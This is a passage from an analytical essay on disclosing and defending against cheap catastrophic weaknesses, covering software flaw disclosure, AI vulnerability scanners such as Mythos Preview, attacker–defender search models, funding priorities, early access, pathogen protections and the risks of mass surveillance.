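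Talking about work can also expose dangers that the people doing it have overlooked. *Bioinfohazards*, by Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, describes a graduate student who mentioned in 1972 that her laboratory might use a virus to move bacterial DNA into animal cells. Another scientist then alerted her supervisor to a risk that the laboratory had not fully considered. The paper also says that a secretive field struggles to attract funding and new researchers. That is a serious problem for work on neglected risks, which may be neglected partly because people won't discuss them.

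### How much to say about each claim

The symmetry argument contains three claims, and people can support each one with a different kind of information.

When the repaired weakness was a cheap way to cause harm, the finder can usually describe it in full once the fix is widely installed, rather than on the day it is released. Trail of Bits reports that good practice is to wait 30 days after a patch before publishing technical details. That gives users time to install it and denies unskilled attackers an easy opportunity. Thirty days may be too short for hospital scanners that only the manufacturer can update, and longer than necessary for a website that its owner repairs in an afternoon. If no fix is possible, as with master keys, the finder can describe what is at risk and what owners can do about it without explaining the method.

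Totals are usually enough to support the second claim, that similar weaknesses remain. Governments and companies deciding how much to spend on repairs need to know how many flaws searchers have found, how many are serious, how long the search took and how many other people reported the same ones. They don't need the location of each flaw, which an attacker would need. Because totals are easy to exaggerate, an independent reviewer can check a random sample in private and publish the share that is real and serious. If a reviewer confirmed 180 out of 200, readers could be fairly confident that the true share was between 85 and 94 per cent without learning about any individual flaw.

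The third is that somebody could use the protection to do harm. Outsiders should examine any control that could be misused this way before anyone builds it, while it is still easy to change or abandon. Outsiders examined the Clipper chip, whose design was partly secret, only after the government had introduced it. For an off switch in AI chips, reviewers would need to know who could use it, how somebody might steal that power, and how owners could restore their chips. Builders can keep passwords and keys secret, but they shouldn't install a design in every chip if it is safe only while nobody understands it.

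General protections need much less caution, since secrecy would mostly just slow their spread.

### Which choices fitted the cases?

People in the seven cases made very different choices about what to release, and most of the choices suited their circumstances. The table splits AI searches for software flaws into two rows, one for Linux and one for Project Glasswing:

| Case | What people released | Did it fit? |
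|---|---|---|
| Asteroid deflection | The whole argument | Yes. No small actor could use it, and governments needed to debate it |
| The WannaCry web address | An account of how it worked, a day after the outbreak | Yes. The worm's makers already knew about the check, and owners needed to hear that they still had to patch |
| Flaws that AI finds in Linux | The flaw at once, but not the test that triggers it | Yes. Others often find the same flaw on the same day |
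| Project Glasswing | Totals and fingerprints first, details later | Partly. Outsiders can't yet judge how serious most of the flaws are |
| DNA order screening | A paper after the repair, with sensitive data for vetted readers only | Yes. A few suppliers could install the repair before the public knew |
| The mirror life warning | The warning and a long technical report | Yes for the warning, less clearly for all the technical detail |
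| AI chip controls | Location software that anyone can inspect | Yes. Owners can check whether it could disable their chips |
| Limits on copying model weights | The idea, but not the exact limit | Yes. Other developers could copy it, and intruders learned little |

If any part of the mirror life technical report supplied one of the hardest missing pieces of the puzzle, the researchers could have shown that part only to reviewers and published the rest.

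Keeping a gap in DNA screening secret for ten months made sense in 2024, when few people seemed likely to try the same experiment. If AI tools make such gaps as easy to find as software flaws, a ten-month wait will mostly protect attackers who already know about them. Suppliers would then need a way to update their screening software within days.

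## Which protective work to put first

A funder who believes that cheap ways to cause a catastrophe probably exist could pay people to find them before anyone else does. The funder could also pay for fixes to known weaknesses, general protections, or controls on who gets a dangerous capability first. The best choice depends largely on how many weaknesses there are. If there are ten, finding and fixing them one at a time will soon leave attackers with none, but if there are ten thousand, an attacker who loses one can use another.

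The more common someone thinks cheap ways to cause a catastrophe are, the weaker the case for searching for them one by one. Software provides the best data on whether such a search leaves fewer to find.

### Does finding flaws use them up?

In 2004 the security engineer Eric Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, argued that it hardly does. When a defender publishes a repair, attackers learn about the flaw and can attack everyone who hasn't installed the repair. If the defender keeps quiet, those attacks happen only if an attacker finds the flaw independently. Publishing therefore reduces the damage only if

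*p* × (*S* + *U*) > *U*

where *p* is the chance that an attacker would otherwise find the flaw, *S* is the damage attackers do while only they know about it, and *U* is the damage they do to slow updaters after it becomes public. If *S* is $5 million and *U* is $10 million, *p* has to be more than two-thirds.

If there are very many flaws, an attacker is unlikely to find that particular one, so *p* is small. Rescorla therefore looked for signs that flaws were running out, using 1,391 flaws from a US government database. In four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, the rate at which people found flaws did not fall significantly as the software aged. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the code, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. On the most favourable reading of the data, half the flaws in a program would be found in about three years (he gives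 both 2.5 and 3.5, and his fitted curve implies 2.8). He suggested moving some effort from finding flaws to patching and recovering from attacks.

Two years later, Ozment and Schechter objected in *Milk or Wine* that the database didn't reliably record when each flaw had entered the code. They went through the history of OpenBSD's code by hand and dated 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years. They found that 87 of these had been there from the start. Reports of the original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. They used a model to estimate that people had found 67.6 per cent of the original flaws by the end, which implies that about 42 remained.

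These results can be reconciled. Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD because its developers took security unusually seriously, and even there it took at least 2.6 years to find half of the original flaws that people eventually reported. That is close to Rescorla's favourable case. They also couldn't measure how hard people were searching, so some of the decline might reflect less effort. Newer code had also added at least 53 more flaws. Shi, Zou and colleagues later studied 22 years of OpenBSD and nine of Firefox in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?* and found that both had become more secure, although developers weren't necessarily writing safer code than before.

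In 2026, Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that had been in the code for most of the period Ozment and Schechter studied. Their estimate of the remaining flaws could cover only the kinds that people could find at the time.

### What AI searches have changed

Old code still seems to contain many undiscovered flaws, even as people search it with better tools. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined a decade of public records. The number of newly published flaws rose from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. From July to October 2026, people reported serious flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025. They see "no sign of exhaustion so far", though they know the age of only 2 to 3 per cent of flaws outside the Linux kernel.

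Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, applied a similar test to his own project in *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026). He reasoned that if tools were finding almost every flaw, the flaws they found should have been in the code for less and less time. That wasn't happening, so he concluded that "we are not close" to zero bugs.

The curl project also shows that a scan that finds little can be misleading. Mythos Preview's first scan of curl found only one minor problem, a result Stenberg credits to decades of careful work (*curl up 2026 summary*, 2026). Yet the release planned for October was to fix 22 vulnerabilities, one of them "rather significant" (Stenberg, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, 2026).

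Luck is part of the explanation. In *HoF-Bench* (2026), a test of AI scanners on known flaws, 62 per cent of the cases in which a scanner found the flaw were ones where it did so in only some of four identical scans. *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection* tested 50 models ten times each on flaws chosen because models detect them inconsistently, and warns that a single scan that finds nothing can be unreliable.

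Repeating a scan can catch flaws that a model missed by chance, but it helps much less with flaws the model can hardly detect. Four independent scans will catch a flaw 94 per cent of the time if each has a 50 per cent chance of catching it, but less than 4 per cent of the time if each has a 1 per cent chance. Repeated scans with one model can therefore stop finding flaws even though a better model would find many more, as Mozilla learned with Firefox. In late October curl joined a free Anthropic service that rescans projects at intervals, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Such a service should help most when Anthropic moves to a better model.

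New code also keeps adding flaws. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models flaws as a pool that programmers refill while searchers drain it. Suppose programmers add 100 flaws a year, and searchers find and remove half of the pool each year. The pool settles at 200 flaws before each year's search and 100 after it, and never empties.

Searching for flaws can still help. AI has weakened Rescorla's argument by raising *p*, the chance that someone else finds the same flaw, since people using similar tools now report the same Linux flaw on the same day. There may be an enormous number of flaws but far fewer that today's tools can find, and attackers are searching for those same ones. Finding them can help if somebody then repairs them, even if this barely reduces the total.

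### When both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe studied what happens when attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding flaws. If a system has *N* flaws, attackers find *A* of them and defenders find *D*, the average number that only the attackers know about is

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

If attackers and defenders each find one of a system's ten flaws, the attackers have a 90 per cent chance of holding a flaw that the defenders missed. If each side finds five, the attackers hold 2.5 such flaws on average. That average falls back to 0.9 if each side finds nine, and to zero if each finds all ten. More searching by both sides helps the attackers at first, because the two sides tend to find different flaws, but later helps the defenders because few flaws are left for them to miss.

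The formula assumes that the two sides search independently, that nobody adds new flaws, and that discoveries rise in proportion to effort until none remain. It also treats every flaw that defenders find as closed. The table shows what happens if they fix only some of them:

| Flaws each side finds, out of 10 | Left for attackers if defenders fix all they find | If they fix half | If they fix a quarter |
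|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 4.4 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 4.95 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 7.5 |

When defenders fix half or less of what they find, attackers gain from every increase in searching until both sides have found all *N* flaws. If *f* is the share that defenders fix, the attackers' total is greatest when each side finds *N* / (2*f*) flaws. More searching favours defence only beyond that number, which is smaller than *N* only if *f* is more than one half.

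In a comparison by Lbath and colleagues, outside maintainers fixed 5 to 26 per cent of the flaws that finders reported in bulk. The rate was 58 to 94 per cent when finders sent a smaller, carefully chosen set. Bulk reporting thus falls short of the one-half threshold. The comparison is rough because the programmes searched different software, some reports were too recent for a fix, and others described problems that didn't need one.

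Changing the other assumptions has mixed effects. Defenders do better if both sides find the same flaws, which is more likely when they use the same AI tools, but worse if programmers add new flaws faster than defenders can remove them.

Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work, and there is little reason to expect the same pattern there. Defenders can search the whole of a program's fixed text, but nobody can go through every possible pathogen and prepare a remedy for each. In biology, a funder may therefore never reach the stage where more searching helps defence.

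### Four uses of the same money

| Use of money | When it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Finding weaknesses | Attackers would soon find the same ones, and somebody is ready to fix them | It can lengthen a queue that nobody is clearing |
| Fixing known weaknesses | Serious reports are waiting | Users still have to install the fix, and attackers may have other ways in |
| General protections | Weaknesses are too many or too varied to list | They may be too weak for the worst case |
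| Limiting who gets a capability first | A few suppliers control it, and defenders can use the delay | The delay may be short, and somebody has to choose who gets access |

To compare finding flaws with fixing them, suppose that a checked report costs $1,000 to produce and a flaw costs $3,000 to repair (both prices are invented). A funder who pays for reports spends $4,000 per fixed flaw if maintainers fix a quarter of the reports they receive, and $20,000 if they fix 5 per cent. In both cases, paying for repairs directly is cheaper. If maintainers fix 90 per cent of reports, as with the best curated programmes, each fix costs about $1,100, so paying for reports is the better choice.

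Even these figures overstate the value of finding flaws, because they are averages. When maintainers are already working at full capacity, one more report may not lead to any more fixes.

Lbath and colleagues likewise advise funders to pay for review and patches rather than more findings, although they call this an untested deduction. Anthropic's original commitments to Project Glasswing did largely the opposite, offering far more in free model use than in money for open-source groups. Partners could use some of that model time to write patches, but maintainers would still have to decide whether to accept them.

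Checking reports of flaws before sending them may be an easy place to start. Maintainers had fixed 25 per cent of the flaws Anthropic reported after a check by an outside security firm, and 5 per cent of those it reported without one. Some of the gap may reflect which flaws the firms chose to check. A researcher who wants to help can confirm each flaw before reporting it and include a proposed fix.

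Faster updating also makes finding vulnerabilities more worthwhile. In Rescorla's formula, cutting the damage after publication from $10 million to $2 million lowers the required *p* from 67 to 29 per cent. In one case that Lbath and colleagues cite, automatic updates reached half of 8.4 million vulnerable machines in 27 days, compared with 41 days for manual updates.

General protections have the best record. Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 measures and rated it strong for only one, programming languages that prevent common memory-handling mistakes. These mistakes fell from 76 per cent of Android's flaws in 2019 to below 20 per cent in 2025. Such languages are a real version of Anderson's compiler because they remove a whole family of flaws without anyone having to find each one.

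Other general protections limit what an attacker can do with a flaw. Firefox runs web pages in a confined space. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that some of the flaws Mythos Preview found would help only an attacker who had already used another flaw to take control inside that space. Willison reports that Firefox's existing layers of defence blocked many of the AI's attempts, even in a year when Mozilla's security fixes rose from between 20 and 30 a month to as many as 423. But Lbath and colleagues found no study that had tested any of the 15 measures against attackers using AI.

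Someone who thinks cheap ways to cause a catastrophe are common should usually fix the serious known weaknesses first, then spend most of the remaining money on general protections. Searching for new weaknesses deserves more money where the owners of the code are ready to fix them, or where a field is so new that nobody has looked.

### Giving defenders a head start

In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues set out the principle of differential technology development, an earlier version of which Bostrom had proposed in 2002. Even if nobody can stop a dangerous technology, people may be able to influence the order in which technologies arrive. Funders and governments can delay technologies that increase risk and speed up those that reduce it, such as safety features for a risky technology, defences against it, and safer substitutes with similar benefits. Postponing asteroid deflection until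 a survey found a threat followed the same logic.

It is hard to know which group a technology belongs to. A vaccine platform or an air filter is mostly protective, but an AI model that finds software flaws helps whoever uses it. Developers can still influence who gets such a tool first.

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, measured the effect of doing this with Mythos Preview by comparing large American firms that had early access with Chinese and Russian technology firms that Anthropic excludes. Relative to the excluded firms, those with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4 per cent before the launch. The chance that attackers were already using a flaw when the firm disclosed it fell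 by 60 to 70 per cent.

These results are encouraging, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. If firms disclose 2,500 flaws instead of 1,000 and attackers still exploit 14, the share exploited falls from 1.4 to 0.56 per cent. Mosk's findings are good evidence that the extra disclosures didn't give attackers an easy supply of new targets. They are weaker evidence that early access prevented attacks, although attacks might have increased without it. Mosk could see when firms released patches but not when users installed them.

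Early access also changed where independent researchers looked for flaws. After the launch, those who had worked only on the chosen firms' products reported 57 per cent fewer flaws in them, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products. This probably helped some firms without access, but they still lacked the best tool. People all over the world use their products, and an attacker who wants to do as much harm as possible can choose the least protected ones.

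The value of a head start depends on how long it lasts. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 four months after Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's own comparison, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 12 per cent of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14 per cent. Using a wider set of tests, Lbath and colleagues put the usual delay at about eight months. In a long-running disclosure programme, the median repair has taken 96 to 119 days in every year since 2016, so four months is barely enough for one round of repairs, before users begin to install them. Defenders gain most from a head start if they have people and money ready when it begins.

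### What if general protections are too weak?

Someone worried about the worst case may think clean air and backups are irrelevant, because a measure that stops an ordinary epidemic could fail against a pathogen designed to spread quickly. If each infected person would otherwise infect two others, protections must block more than half of transmission for the epidemic to shrink, but if each would infect eight, they must block more than 87.5 per cent.

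Several modest protections can add up to a strong one. Three measures that each halve transmission would together reduce eight new infections per infected person to one, the point at which an epidemic stops growing. This assumes that the measures work independently and that people use all of them nearly everywhere, which would be difficult to achieve. Even partial success would slow the spread and give people more time to develop a vaccine.

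Some hazards would still get past general protections. Air filters in offices, for instance, wouldn't protect crops or ecosystems from mirror bacteria. If no plausible protection works after a hazard is released, preventing its creation has to come first, even though general protections are the better investment against most other threats.

### When the fear becomes the danger

A belief that catastrophe is cheap to cause can also justify very intrusive government, because if anyone might destroy civilisation, it can seem reasonable to watch everyone. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and computers and officials monitor the recordings. Bostrom offers it as an extreme possibility to think through and acknowledges that a tyrant could abuse it. A government could abuse the system even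 if the threat used to justify it never existed.

Mass surveillance would also be bad at singling out the few people it was meant to catch. Suppose a monitoring system identifies all 8,000 people who, at the low end of Bostrom's guess, would destroy civilisation. If it also wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand, it flags eight million innocent people, a thousand for every real threat. Investigators would have to clear nearly everyone flagged, and those with the power to investigate could harass their opponents instead.

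Defenders of stronger controls can answer that governments seldom need to watch everybody. DNA screening checks orders for one product at a few companies, and most people will never place such an order. This kind of control affects far fewer people and is easier for outsiders to audit. But the argument doesn't apply if the ingredients of a catastrophe are as common as glass and batteries. People would then have to choose between danger and intrusion, and anyone asking for new powers should have to produce strong evidence that the danger exists.

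Early access to AI models concentrates power differently, because a private company decides whose software becomes safer first. Mosk compares Anthropic's restriction to an export control. In June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries but did not name them. Published criteria and a fixed end date would make favouritism harder while preserving most of the security benefit. If the evidence for a danger has to stay secret, independent reviewers can examine it before a company or government receives any special power based on it.

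Funders can also ask whether they would regret funding a measure if there turned out to be no cheap way to cause the catastrophe it guards against. Clean indoor air would still prevent colds and flu, backups would still protect people's data when disks fail, and fixing software flaws would still leave ordinary criminals fewer opportunities. But a surveillance system built for a threat that didn't exist would have costs and potential for abuse without any benefit.
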